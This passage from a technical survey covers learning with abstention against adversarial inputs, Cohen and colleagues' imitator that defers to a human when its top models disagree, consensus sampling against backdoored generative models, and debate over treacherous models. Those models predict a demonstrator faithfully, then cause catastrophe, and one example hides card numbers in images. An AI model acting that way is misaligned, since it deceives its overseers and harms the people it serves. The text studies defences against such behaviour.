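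$$5\,\frac{\rho_{k+1}(V)}{\rho_k(V)} \;\le\; 5\,\frac{T^{-(k+1)}}{T^{-k}} \;=\; \frac5T .$$

The middle step holds because the learner goes down to level $k$ only when $\rho_{k+1}$ is tiny. This gives at most five wrongful abstentions per level on average, and Goel and colleagues bound the total by $6d$, which is 60 for $d=10$.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* improves on this by combining all the levels into one weighted sum. For any $\beta>0$, its learner makes at most $d\ln(1+\beta)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes and, in expectation, at most $2T/\beta$ wrongful abstentions over $T$ rounds. With $d=10$ and $\beta$ equal to a million, the bounds for a million rounds are about 480 mistakes and an expected two wrongful abstentions, however many messages the adversary inserts.

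### When the learner does not know what is ordinary

Knowing the distribution is a demanding assumption. With $d=10$ and a million rounds, the algorithm of Goel and colleagues has to detect when a probability falls below $10^{-60}$. Past messages are a poor substitute for the distribution, because the adversary may have written most of them. Suppose the learner estimates the chance of disagreement by removing each past message in turn and checking whether the others determine its answer. An adversary can then send a thousand copies of one message. Each copy determines the answer to the others, so the estimate falls towards zero, although the learner has learned nothing more about ordinary messages.

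Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that this ignorance unavoidably worsens the learner's performance, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Suppose a shop sorts its products into nested categories, each with 1,000 subcategories. The employee grants refunds only along one chain of categories, with one department, one product line within it, one model within that, and so on. The adversary divides a million rounds into 1,000 blocks. The requests in each block come from the 1,000 subcategories of one category on the chain, and each new block goes one level deeper. One block, chosen at random, is the ordinary mail, and the adversary inserts all the others.

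Refusing a request from a new subcategory has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, because the request may be the next link in the chain. Abstaining has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as an error, because the request may come from the ordinary block. Either way, the expected number of errors over all the rounds is of order $\sqrt T$. A learner that knew the distribution could recognise the ordinary block and abstain in all the others.

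Yu and Blanchard extended this to a whole range of tradeoffs. For a class of VC dimension 1, and for every α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces any given learner to make at least $T^\alpha/32$ mistakes or at least $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ wrongful abstentions, on average. In a million rounds, this means:

| α | Mistakes, at least | Or wrongful abstentions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 500,000 |
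| 1/4 | 1 | 15,800 |
| 1/2 | 31 | 500 |
| 3/4 | 988 | 16 |

So a learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below about one, whatever the adversary does, must sometimes hand over nearly 16,000 ordinary messages. This holds for classes like the chain of categories, but not for every class of VC dimension 1. The unanimity rule makes no mistakes on thresholds, which also have VC dimension 1, and abstains very few times.

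Yu and Blanchard also gave the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution. The algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs a separate learner for every small subset of the rounds and every way of answering them. Each learner treats its subset as a sample of ordinary messages and uses it to estimate shattering probabilities. At least one learner gets a subset made up entirely of ordinary messages, with the right answers, and that learner performs well. AbstainBoost combines the learners through a series of majority votes, so that the result is not much worse than the best of them. This proves that learning is possible, but the algorithm is impractical, since a million rounds would require more than $10^{5000}$ learners.

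For any α up to 1/3, AbstainBoost's bounds are on the order of $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes and $T^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At α = 1/4 and a million rounds, both figures are about 31,600, or 3% of the messages. But the full abstention bound includes a factor of $d^2(\log T)^{5/3}$, which is about 80 even for $d=1$. This raises the bound to about 2.5 million wrongful abstentions in a million rounds, so it guarantees nothing about how often the algorithm wrongly abstains.

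*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* has since closed most of the gap. Its algorithm makes on the order of $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions for any α below 1, and a matching lower bound shows that no learner can improve on these rates for all classes. The algorithm gives a weight to each set of past messages that the candidates could still answer in every possible way. It adds up the weights without dividing by the number of messages, so copies cannot dilute the total, and it does not estimate any probability. For $d=1$ and a million rounds, the balanced version (α = 1/2) has about 1,000 errors of each kind, ignoring constants. Including the constant from the proof raises the limit on mistakes to about 6,900. In the same setting, the learner that knows the distribution makes at most 48 mistakes and wrongly abstains twice.

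### Adversaries that react

These general guarantees for an unknown distribution hold only against an oblivious adversary, which fixes its inputs and their timing in advance. A fraudster who rewrites a request after each refusal is adaptive, so the guarantees don't cover that case. If the learner knows the distribution, its guarantees also hold against adaptive adversaries.

Without that knowledge, the learner has to judge its surviving candidates by their behaviour on past messages. An adaptive adversary can mislead it by choosing inputs that leave candidates which nearly always agree on the ordinary messages seen so far but still disagree on ordinary mail in general.

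Researchers have proved guarantees against adaptive adversaries for some classes. Goel and colleagues cover every class of VC dimension 1, as well as rules that approve a request if each of several numbers lies within a range. For rules with three such numbers, such as price, delay and account age, their bounds over a million rounds are about 6,400 mistakes and 13,000 wrongful abstentions. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, Edelman and Goel bound the sum of mistakes and wrongful abstentions over $T$ rounds by about $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million rounds, before constants and logarithms.

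*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* covers linear rules with any number $p$ of features, but its abstention bound includes a factor of $p^5(\log T)^5$. For two features and a million rounds, that factor alone is about 16 million. The proof also covers other classes with a finite "reduction dimension", which limits how many different sets of survivors a few answers can leave. No one has proved whether a learner can keep both errors sublinear for every class of finite VC dimension, against an adaptive adversary and without knowing the distribution.

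A company with an archive of mail from before any attack has samples of ordinary mail but doesn't know its distribution. Edelman and Goel list as an open problem how many samples such a learner needs. Yu and Blanchard's proof partly answers this for oblivious adversaries, with very large constants. For $d=1$, about 330 million clean messages are enough to guarantee fewer than 35 mistakes, and at most 18,000 wrongful abstentions in expectation, over the next million rounds.

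### Correct answers and equal costs

In all these models, the adversary chooses the inputs but never the answers to them. Researchers call this a clean-label adversary. A fraudster can send the company any message, but the record of the employee's decision stays correct, so the learner gets true information about the employee even from a hostile message.

True information can still mislead a learner. Heinzler gives the example of a company that floods the internet with articles that really are positive about its brand. A language model trained to detect opinions in text may then associate the brand's name with praise. Edelman and Goel point out that earlier work found that straight-line rules in a plane cannot be learned robustly under clean-label attacks if the learner must always answer. Their bound for the same rules when the learner may abstain shows how much abstaining can help.

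These proofs no longer apply if the employee's answers can be wrong, because one wrong answer can make the learner delete the true candidate, as in KWIK learning.

The models also assume that ordinary mail never changes. If the company starts selling in a new country, the new customers' messages count as inserted ones. The bound on mistakes still covers these messages, but the assistant could abstain on every one without adding to its abstention error, even though a person would then have to answer them.

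These guarantees also count every mistake equally. That is reasonable for the application that motivates *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs*, in which a processor guesses which branch of a program will run next and a wrong guess wastes a little computation. But unlike KWIK learners, these learners sometimes predict while the surviving candidates still disagree, if a mistake would rule out enough candidates, regardless of how much harm it would do. If the assistant can also approve transfers from the company's main account, the adversary can make it guess on one of those transfers.

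## A Bayesian imitator that acts only when its models agree

The Halving algorithm, KWIK learning's enumeration algorithm, and most of the abstaining learners delete candidates that answer wrongly. This does not work when the demonstrator is an employee who approves borderline refunds about two times in three, because no single decision can rule out a candidate that gives both approval and refusal some probability. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for demonstrators like this. It tracks how likely each candidate is to be the true one, and it tends to let the demonstrator decide when the plausible candidates disagree.

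The setting is unusually general. A candidate can give any probabilities to the possible actions and can use the whole history, so the employee can grow stricter over the years. The environment can also react to the whole history, as an adaptive fraudster would, and it never restarts. The main assumption is realizability, but the list of candidates can be infinite if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If an event would have been very unlikely with the employee in charge, the central theorem limits how likely it is with the imitator in charge.

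### The algorithm

Each candidate $\pi$ starts with a positive prior weight $w(\pi)$, and the weights add up to 1. After a query, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the demonstrator's decision, and then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. If $a_k$ is the demonstrator's decision at query $k$ and $h_k$ is the history before it, the posterior weight is

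$$w(\pi \mid h)\;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{\text{queries } k}\pi(a_k\mid h_k).$$

The imitator's own decisions leave the weights alone, because they are no evidence about the demonstrator. For each new message, the imitator does the following:

1. Rank the candidates by posterior weight.
2. Form the "top set". A candidate belongs to it if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
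3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to 1 or less. With the leftover probability θ, query the demonstrator.

Suppose α is 0.1 and four candidates remain for a refund request:

| Candidate | Weight | Approve | Refuse | Offer a voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
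| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Lowest in the top set | | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Model C is included because its weight is above the required 0.095. The imitator ignores model D because its weight is below the required 0.1. The lowest probabilities that the included models assign to each action add up to 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of a query.

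If B is the true model of the employee, the customer gets a refusal with probability 0.10 from the imitator acting alone, plus 0.25 × 0.10 from the employee after a query. The total is 0.125, which is 1.25 times the employee's own rate, or $1+\theta$ times. No action can exceed the employee's rate by a larger factor while the true model is in the top set, because the imitator's own probability for an action is at most the employee's, and a query adds at most θ times the employee's probability. Most of what follows depends on this inequality.

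If any model in the top set gives zero probability to an action, such as emptying the company's account, the imitator will not take that action on its own. A query makes the top set more accurate. If the employee responds to this query with a voucher, B's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.59.

A smaller α makes the imitator consult more candidates and therefore query more. The candidate ranked $n$th holds at most $1/n$ of the combined weight of the first $n$, so the top set never has more than $1/\alpha$ members. The top set is therefore finite even if the class contains every computer program that outputs decision probabilities, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting such a class to programs that run in linear time, which makes the imitator computable but still far from practical.

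### A travel agent with three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants. In each of 32,768 steps, one client wants a recommendation with probability 1/4, two others want one with probability 1/16 each, and otherwise there is nothing to do. The agent decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic interior. For each client and feature, the agent chooses "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so three clients and four features give $3^{12}$, or 531,441, candidate models.

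Clients leave if they notice a poor imitation. Each client has preferred probabilities for the four features, and the human agent's recommendations always match them. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities than under the preferred ones. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits the first time one is missing, which had probability zero under their preferences.

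With α set to $10^{-14}$, the imitator averaged 487 queries per run over 20 runs, and no client quit. Requests arrived on about 12,288 of the steps, so the agent had to handle roughly 4% of the requests.

Step 1,000 of one run shows how cautious this α makes the imitator. For one possible recommendation to the second client, the best-supported model gave a probability of 0.222, and another model in the top set gave 0.111. The imitator used the lower figure, even though the other model had only about a four-millionth of the best-supported model's weight.

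The example suits the algorithm because the class contains the true model by construction, and each query gives evidence about four features at once, so wrong models lose weight quickly. It shows that the method can work with few queries, but it gives little evidence about classes in which wrong models are hard to tell from the right one.

### What the theorems bound

Let $w$ now stand for the prior weight of the true model, $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ for the query probability in step $t$. One quantity appears in nearly all the results:

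$$s = \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The first result limits querying. Over the imitator's whole life,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\le s .$$

The expected number of steps with a query probability above 10% is therefore at most $1000s$. The total number of queries may still grow forever, but the expected total in $t$ steps is at most $t^{2/3}s^{1/3}$, so the average rate falls towards zero. The other results would be trivial without a bound like this on queries, because an imitator that always asks the human what to do is a perfect copy.

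The second result is that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

To prove it, Cohen and colleagues track the reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight, which starts at $1/w$. A surprising decision by the demonstrator can raise this reciprocal, but its expected value never increases. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most $\alpha/w$ of ever rising from $1/w$ to $1/\alpha$. As long as the reciprocal stays below $1/\alpha$, the true model's weight is above $\alpha$, which is enough to put the model in the top set.

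While the true model is there, the imitator's own probabilities are never too high, only too low, and the shortfalls add up to exactly θ. If B is the true model in the refund example, the shortfalls are 0.10 for approving, 0 for refusing and 0.15 for the voucher, or 0.25 in all. The query probability is thus also a measure of how far the imitator is from the demonstrator, and the bound on querying becomes a convergence theorem. If $d_t$ is this distance in step $t$, then

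$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t d_t^{\,3}\;\Big|\;\text{truth stays in the top set}\Big]\le\frac{s}{1-\alpha/w}.$$

A good match on each decision does not ensure that events unfold as they would have with the demonstrator, because small differences can accumulate. The next theorem therefore compares entire histories by their KL divergence. This is the average, over the histories that the imitator produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each history is with the imitator than with the demonstrator. Given that the truth stays in the top set, the divergence after $t$ steps is at most

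$$\frac{s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}-\ln\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\right).$$

The total divergence can keep growing, but the divergence per step goes to zero. KL divergence is not symmetric, and measured in this direction it becomes infinite if the imitator brings about something the demonstrator never would. It penalizes the imitator less for failing to do something the demonstrator sometimes does.

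The last theorem concerns a bad event within the first $t$ steps. Let $d$ be its probability with the demonstrator acting throughout, and $p$ the probability that it happens with the imitator while the true model stays in the top set. The proof shows that

$$p\cdot\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t^2 s}{p}\right)^{1/3}\right]\le d .$$

Each step can raise the event's probability by a factor of at most $1+\theta$, so over $t$ steps the factor is at most $e$ to the power of the summed query probabilities. That sum is at most $(t^2s)^{1/3}$ on average, but the bad event could happen mostly when querying goes on for unusually long, so the bound has to use $s/p$ in place of $s$. Solving the resulting inequality for $p$ gives the published theorem. When $d$ is extremely small, the bound on $p$ is about $t^2s/\ln(1/d)^3$, which goes to zero slowly as $d$ does.

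The overall chance of the bad event is at most $p + \alpha/w$. The $\alpha/w$ term covers the case where the true model has left the top set, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Harm without a ceiling

Regret bounds guarantee nothing useful if a single decision can do unlimited harm. Cohen and colleagues argue that comparing the imitator with the demonstrator avoids this problem. People tolerate a one-in-ten chance of some misfortunes, but they keep the chance of devastating events well below 1%. A rise from one in a billion to 1% should therefore worry us far more than a rise from 1% to 2%. If the demonstrator would never let something happen, there may be an arbitrarily good reason. The theorem accounts for such reasons without requiring anyone to list the dangerous events or specify how bad each would be.

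The guarantee is strong for events that the demonstrator would never cause. If $d$ is zero, $p$ is zero too, and only $\alpha/w$ remains. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely candidates and the employee would never empty the company's account. With $\alpha$ at $10^{-9}$, the chance that the assistant ever causes this is about one in a million, no matter how many messages arrive. The enormous $s$ affects only how many queries the assistant might need.

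Real employees are never quite that reliable, but the factor $1+\theta$, which is at most 2, still gives a good limit for a catastrophe that takes a single decision. If the employee's chance of emptying the account is at most one in a trillion in every possible situation, the assistant's is at most two in a trillion per message. Over 10 million messages, the total chance is at most one in 50,000, plus $\alpha/w$.

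The harder cases are harms that build up over many decisions, none of them alarming. An assistant might drive away a supplier through a hundred replies, each slightly curter than usual. The employee might send any one of these replies but would almost never send all of them. The factors from the individual replies multiply, so the theorem needs the full exponential.

This also limits how well the theorem handles unbounded harm. As an event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, the bound on $p$ falls only as the inverse cube of the logarithm of $1/d$. If the possible harm grows faster than the cube of that logarithm, the theorem does not keep the expected harm low.

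### Numbers in the theorems

Take the smallest interesting case, with two equally likely candidates, two possible actions and α = 0.05. Then

$$s = 2\times 20^3\times(48+12) = 960{,}000.$$

Over 100 messages, $(t^2s)^{1/3}$ is about 2,125. The bound on $p$ falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of the event is below $e^{-2125}$, or about $10^{-923}$. For the bound to be 1%, that probability would have to be about $10^{-4286}$. Even then, the true model has up to a 10% chance of leaving the top set, because $\alpha/w$ is 0.1.

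The figure of 2,125 is also the theorem's limit on the expected number of queries in 100 messages, although that number cannot exceed 100. For an event's probability over 100 messages, a cruder argument gives a much tighter limit than the theorem. Each step at most doubles the probability, so 100 steps raise it by a factor of at most $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The limit is therefore below 1 for any event whose probability under the demonstrator is below $10^{-31}$. The theorem gives the tighter limit only after about $3s$ steps, or 2.9 million messages. By then, both limits are useless unless the demonstrator's probability is below about $e^{-2{,}000{,}000}$.

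If both candidates are deterministic, the imitator makes at most one query. The first time they disagree, every action has probability zero under at least one of them, so the imitator is certain to query, and the answer eliminates one candidate.

The gap is even wider for the travel agent. There are 17 actions, the 16 combinations of features and doing nothing. If all the models start with equal weight, then

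$$s = 17\times 10^{42}\times(24\times 531{,}441+12)\approx 2.2\times10^{50}.$$

This is the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities, which can't exceed 32,768 in that many steps. The corresponding limit on the expected number of queries is about $6\times10^{19}$, and the imitator made 487 queries. The only figure that is useful as it stands is the probability that the true model ever leaves the top set, which is at most about one in 190 million.

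Cohen and colleagues call the dependence of these bounds on α unfortunate and say they reached it by a roundabout proof that they do not know how to improve. In their online post about the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, they write that the bounds "could be made much tighter". A reader asked whether the imitator's chance of causing a catastrophe could be kept within $1+\varepsilon$ times the demonstrator's. A coauthor replied that this was probably possible but unproved, and was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique and not in the algorithm.

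It is possible to see where the factors in $s$ come from:

- The weighted average of the top $n$ models has a total expected squared error of at most $6/w+3$.
- A model with a share α of that average can be wrong by about $1/\alpha$ times as much as the average, which gives $1/\alpha^2$ once squared.
- The top set may hold $1/\alpha$ models, and the proof adds up their errors as if all of them mattered, which brings the factor to $1/\alpha^3$.
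- The imitator sees the demonstrator's decision only when it queries. This adds another factor of $\theta_t$ and turns a bound on squares into a weaker one on cubes.

The third of these steps looks especially wasteful when, as in the small example, only a couple of models are ever in contention.

### Averaging the models or giving each a veto

The factor $1/w$ has a deeper cause. The standard Bayesian method predicts with a mixture, which averages all the candidates' predictions according to their posterior weights. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, set out the classic result that a mixture's total expected squared error, over an unlimited number of predictions, is at most $\ln(1/w)$. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, this is about 6.9. They proved that predictors relying on the single best-supported candidate have a bound of order $1/w$,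 and that this bound can't be improved much in general.

One of their examples can be adapted to refunds. Suppose the employee approves every request. One candidate always predicts approval, and each of its 1,023 rivals switches from predicting approval to predicting refusal at a different one of the first 1,023 requests. All 1,024 candidates start with equal weight. On each of the first 1,023 requests, exactly one surviving candidate predicts refusal. It has the same weight as each candidate that predicts approval, so a predictor that compares only the best candidate for each answer gives both answers a probability of one half, and its total squared error is 511.5. The mixture adds up the weights of all the surviving candidates behind each answer. It gives refusal a probability of only 1/1,024 on the first request, and its total squared error is about 1.3.

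With α below 1/1,024, Cohen and colleagues' imitator would query on all 1,023 requests, as KWIK learning's enumeration algorithm does. Each time, one candidate in the top set assigns approval a probability of zero, so the imitator can't approve the request without querying.

The mixture averages over all the models, so despite looking far superior, it can give some probability to an action that the true model rules out. Suppose a candidate with a weight of 0.001 gives probability 1 to the employee now emptying the company's account, and all the others, including the true model, give it probability 0. A system that acts on the mixture's probabilities empties the account one time in a thousand, which adds only about two millionths to the squared error. The imitator queries instead, provided that the true model is in the top set. To get this protection, it has to keep every plausible model under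 consideration until the evidence eliminates it, and in the worst case the evidence eliminates them one at a time.

Cohen and colleagues' bound on querying grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$, because it includes a factor of $1/\alpha^3$ and α has to be smaller than $w$. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights and equal prior probability on every setting, $\ln(1/w)$ is about 11 billion, which is large but conceivable as a number of examples, while $1/w^4$ is 2 to the power of 64 billion.

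The bounds may be much better for ordinary model classes than in the worst case. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, found that the gap between $\ln(1/w)$ and $1/w$ persists even when every candidate is a coin with a different bias. But under mild conditions on the prior weights, the single best model does nearly as well as the mixture. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* concludes that anyone relying on a single model must choose the class and the prior carefully, while a mixture can handle unfavourable classes but needs more computation. Nobody has proved a comparable improvement for the imitator's top set. Classes that would prevent one include those with many treacherous models, which predict the demonstrator well until a wrong prediction serves some other end.

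### Choosing α

Developers have to set α below $w$, preferably by a few orders of magnitude. If α is above $w$, the guarantee that the true model stays in the top set is vacuous. But developers do not know $w$, because they do not know which model is the true one, and Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating $w$.

With 1,024 equally likely candidates, $w$ is at least known, and an α of $10^{-5}$ keeps the chance of losing the true model to about 1%. For approve-or-refuse decisions, $s$ is then $4.9\times10^{19}$, so the limit on expected queries allows the imitator to ask about every message until that many have arrived. Reducing the chance of losing the true model to 0.1% multiplies $s$ by a thousand and the limit on expected queries by ten.

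Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision, then using the final weights as the new prior. If half of the remaining candidates confidently disagree with each decision, the true model's weight roughly doubles each time, and nine decisions could raise it from 1/1,024 to about one half. If the other candidates each disagree at a different time, as in the refund example, the true model's weight hardly changes.

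The proven bound is weak even after the best outcome of such a period. If the true model's weight gets close to 1, so that an α of 0.01 keeps the chance of losing that model to about 1%, then $s$ is about 72 million for two actions. Over a billion messages, the expected number of queries is at most 416 million, so the employee might still have to handle up to 42% of the mail.

### When no candidate is the true one

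A system that models the entire world must also model itself. Modelling only a person avoids this difficulty because, as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* notes, the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator. But Cohen and colleagues accept that realizability is infeasible in many real settings.

If the true model isn't among the candidates, the argument that keeps its weight from collapsing doesn't apply, and the algorithm can fail without warning, as KWIK learning can. For example, if the employee is more generous on public holidays and no candidate takes the calendar into account, the models in the top set may all agree on the wrong response.

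Poland and Hutter report that both mixtures and single-model predictors need realizability in general, although predictions can remain good if some candidate is close enough to the truth in a suitable sense. Cohen and colleagues think a similar result is plausible for their imitator, though they don't prove it. If the best approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes certain bad events, perhaps the imitator rarely causes them either.

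Any practical version would add its own errors, because nobody can compute the posterior over a large model class exactly. One obvious substitute is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the demonstrator's decisions. In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a reader objected that such networks might agree on a wrong answer because they share an architecture and training data. A co-author agreed, replying that the result solves the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Another commenter compared ordinary neural network training to picking the single best-supported model, which would leave no set of top models to check for agreement. Others suggested that repeated training from random starting points might supply one.

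### A fair environment

The KL bound and the theorem on unlikely events also require the environment and the demonstrator to be "fair", which Cohen and colleagues define as not depending on the record of who made which decision. The same reply must have the same consequences whether the employee or the assistant sent it. Otherwise, even a perfect copy of the employee could lead to different events.

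Offices are often unfair in this sense. Suppose the bank phones to confirm any transfer that the employee orders but executes automated ones immediately. The assistant's mistyped account numbers could then cost money while the phone call catches the employee's, even if both mistype equally often. Customers may also write differently once they suspect that a machine is answering.

The demonstrator can also break the condition. An employee who handles only the 4% of requests that the assistant passes on may become less familiar with the rest, or answer in a hurry because the assistant seems to be doing well. The employee's decisions then depend on who handled the earlier messages, so the theorem's comparison with an employee who does all the work no longer holds. One commenter on the post worried that an attacker might exploit the physical differences between an action by a person and the same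 action by an AI, since the two are never physically identical events.

The results on querying, the top set and convergence do not need fairness. Neither does the limit for single-decision catastrophes, as long as the employee's chance of making the disastrous decision stays tiny after every possible record. A company could therefore rely on that limit with fewer assumptions than the theorem about events in general requires.

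### Consensus without a demonstrator

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use nearly the same rule without assuming that any model is exactly right. They assume that at least $m$ of $k$ generative models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the $m$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to the output, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. If it rejects $R$ outputs in a row, it abstains.

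For any set of unsafe outputs, the algorithm's chance of producing one is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $m$ safest models. When $m$ and $R$ are both 1, the algorithm produces each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, as in step 3 of the imitator. With candidates A, B and C from the refund example, it would abstain 25% of the time. Allowing three attempts would reduce this to 1.6% but triple the limit on risk.

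The algorithm doesn't require anyone to recognise an unsafe output. One motivating case is a model that hides a credit card number in an innocent-looking picture so that no inspection of the picture can detect it. That model gives the picture a much higher probability than the other models do, so the algorithm will probably reject the picture.

The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, whereas Cohen and colleagues bound events over a whole history. Leaked information can add up over repeated calls, and the method does not address harms that arise from several interactions. It also needs the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even benign language models may overlap very little, and the algorithm would then nearly always abstain. They expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would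 have to plant a backdoor in more than $k-m$ of the models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models at once.

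## Adversarial experts: hostile models and hostile demonstrators

In online learning, "expert" can mean a candidate model or the person whose decisions the learner copies, such as a company employee. An adversarial expert may be a treacherous model, which predicts the employee's decisions correctly for years and then, at a well-chosen moment, wrongly predicts that the employee would empty the company's account. It may also be an employee who makes bad decisions. Asking the employee what they would do is a good defence against a treacherous model, but it only gives a dishonest employee more influence.

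### Christiano's example

A hypothesis class can include treacherous models without anyone intending it. A class broad enough to contain an accurate model of a person, such as all computer programs up to some length, also contains programs that pursue their own goals. In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of a program that simulates an alien civilisation. Its inhabitants work out that they are in a simulation, predict well enough for the learner to rely on them, and then turn against the learner.

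Paul Christiano began that discussion with a hard case. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely candidates, one of them true, and 1,024 decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all 1,023 treacherous candidates recommend the same disastrous action, and only the true model recommends against it. On each of the other 1,023 decisions, a different treacherous candidate recommends against the right action, and all the other candidates, including the true model, recommend it.

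The assistant therefore always sees one candidate disagreeing with all the others. Following the majority is right 1,023 times and catastrophic once, and the assistant can't tell from the votes which one is catastrophic. If it queries on a random half of the decisions and otherwise follows the majority, it has about a 50% chance of disaster. To be safe, it has to keep querying until the dangerous decision comes up, which could take 1,023 queries.

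So the number of queries can grow with the inverse of the true model's prior weight. Christiano thought this weight was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a model of a person, so its inverse would have more than 30 trillion digits.

Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, considered the example unrealistic. He argued that most of the wrong candidates are bad at predicting the employee early on, so each query eliminates a large share of them. The number of queries in this phase grows only with the logarithm of the inverse weight. The remaining candidates all predict the employee well, and the number of further queries depends on how much weight the treacherous ones have relative to the true one. Christiano replied that if safety relies on this argument, the theorem should include it. Cohen agreed, but suspected that a formal version might just restate the argument in symbols and call it an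 assumption.

### Kosoy's voting rule

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm whose cost depends on this relative weight. She assumed that all the treacherous models together have a prior weight of at most ε, and that the true model has at least δ. For deterministic candidates and approve-or-refuse decisions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard every candidate with a prior weight below δ.
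2. For each request, add up the prior weights of the surviving candidates that would approve it, and of those that would refuse it.
3. If one option leads by more than ε, or the other has no support at all, take the leading option.
4. Otherwise, query the employee and delete every candidate that disagrees with the answer.

Treacherous models cannot produce a lead of more than ε, because their combined weight is at most ε. The option the assistant takes would still be ahead without them.

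At each query, the two sides differ by at most ε, so while the total weight is well above ε, the answer removes nearly half of it. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, about 20 queries bring the total down to roughly ε. Each survivor has a weight of at least δ, so only about 1,000 can be left, and every further query deletes at least one. In general, the number of queries is of the order of

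$$\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta},$$

or about 1,000 for these figures.

The rule doesn't reduce the number of queries in Christiano's example, where ε/δ is 1,023. But if only ten of the 1,024 candidates were treacherous, about 20 queries would be enough. Christiano accepted that Kosoy had settled the question for deterministic demonstrators. For people whose decisions vary at random, he expected to need about $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$ queries, which is about a million in his example. With such demonstrators, a treacherous model could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making a prediction that one answer can refute.

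### Harm from harmless steps

Kosoy's rule doesn't ensure that the assistant copies the employee, because most of the honest candidates may be wrong about a request. If they outvote the true model by enough, the assistant acts on their error without asking. Kosoy assumed that a predictor built only from honest candidates is safe, and said she would like a formal justification.

She had already pointed out one way it could fail. Suppose one honest candidate changes a customer's bank details on request, but phones the customer before paying a refund. Another pays without phoning, but changes bank details only after checking the customer's identity. Neither would pay a customer's refund to a stranger, but an assistant that follows the first candidate on Monday and the second on Tuesday might, because it could change the bank details at the stranger's request and then pay the refund without phoning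 the customer.

As a remedy, Kosoy suggested assuming that any dangerous strategy takes a long program to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator. Harmless candidates would then be unlikely to produce such a strategy by accident.

The imitator that acts only when its top models agree is less exposed to this problem. If the candidates are deterministic and the true model is in the top set, every step it takes is one the employee would have taken in the same situation. This protection requires more queries, because the imitator must query whenever any candidate in the top set disagrees with the others.

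### How much weight treacherous models have

If the prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, a small difference in length can make ε/δ enormous. For example, if the true model takes 100 more bits to write down than a treacherous one, the ratio is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Eight billion people each answering one query a second would need about five trillion years to answer that many. Yet 100 bits is only a ten-billionth of a model a trillion bits long. Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of $2^{100}$ or more.

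Cohen's best guess was that the honest model would be shorter than the treacherous one. A treacherous model has to work out what the employee would do and also decide when to give a false answer, so removing the second part would leave a shorter, honest program. Christiano objected that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He also noted that if Cohen's argument worked, developers could use the shortest model that fits the data without further protection. Cohen said that he mainly expected this to be the case, and that he studied treacherous models in case he was wrong.

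Kosoy first argued that if malicious simulations had so much weight, people would probably be living in one, and AI would be a minor problem by comparison. She later withdrew this argument. An ordinary model of the world has to specify both the laws of physics and where in the world the learner's data come from. A model in which simulators look for learners worth attacking can specify that location much more briefly, so it may receive a high weight even if it is false.

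Kosoy proposed changing the prior so that specifying the location would reduce each hypothesis's weight very little. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any flaw left in the prior. Kosoy was more optimistic because she expected most flaws to raise or lower the weights of honest and malicious models by similar amounts.

### Whether treacherous models would err together

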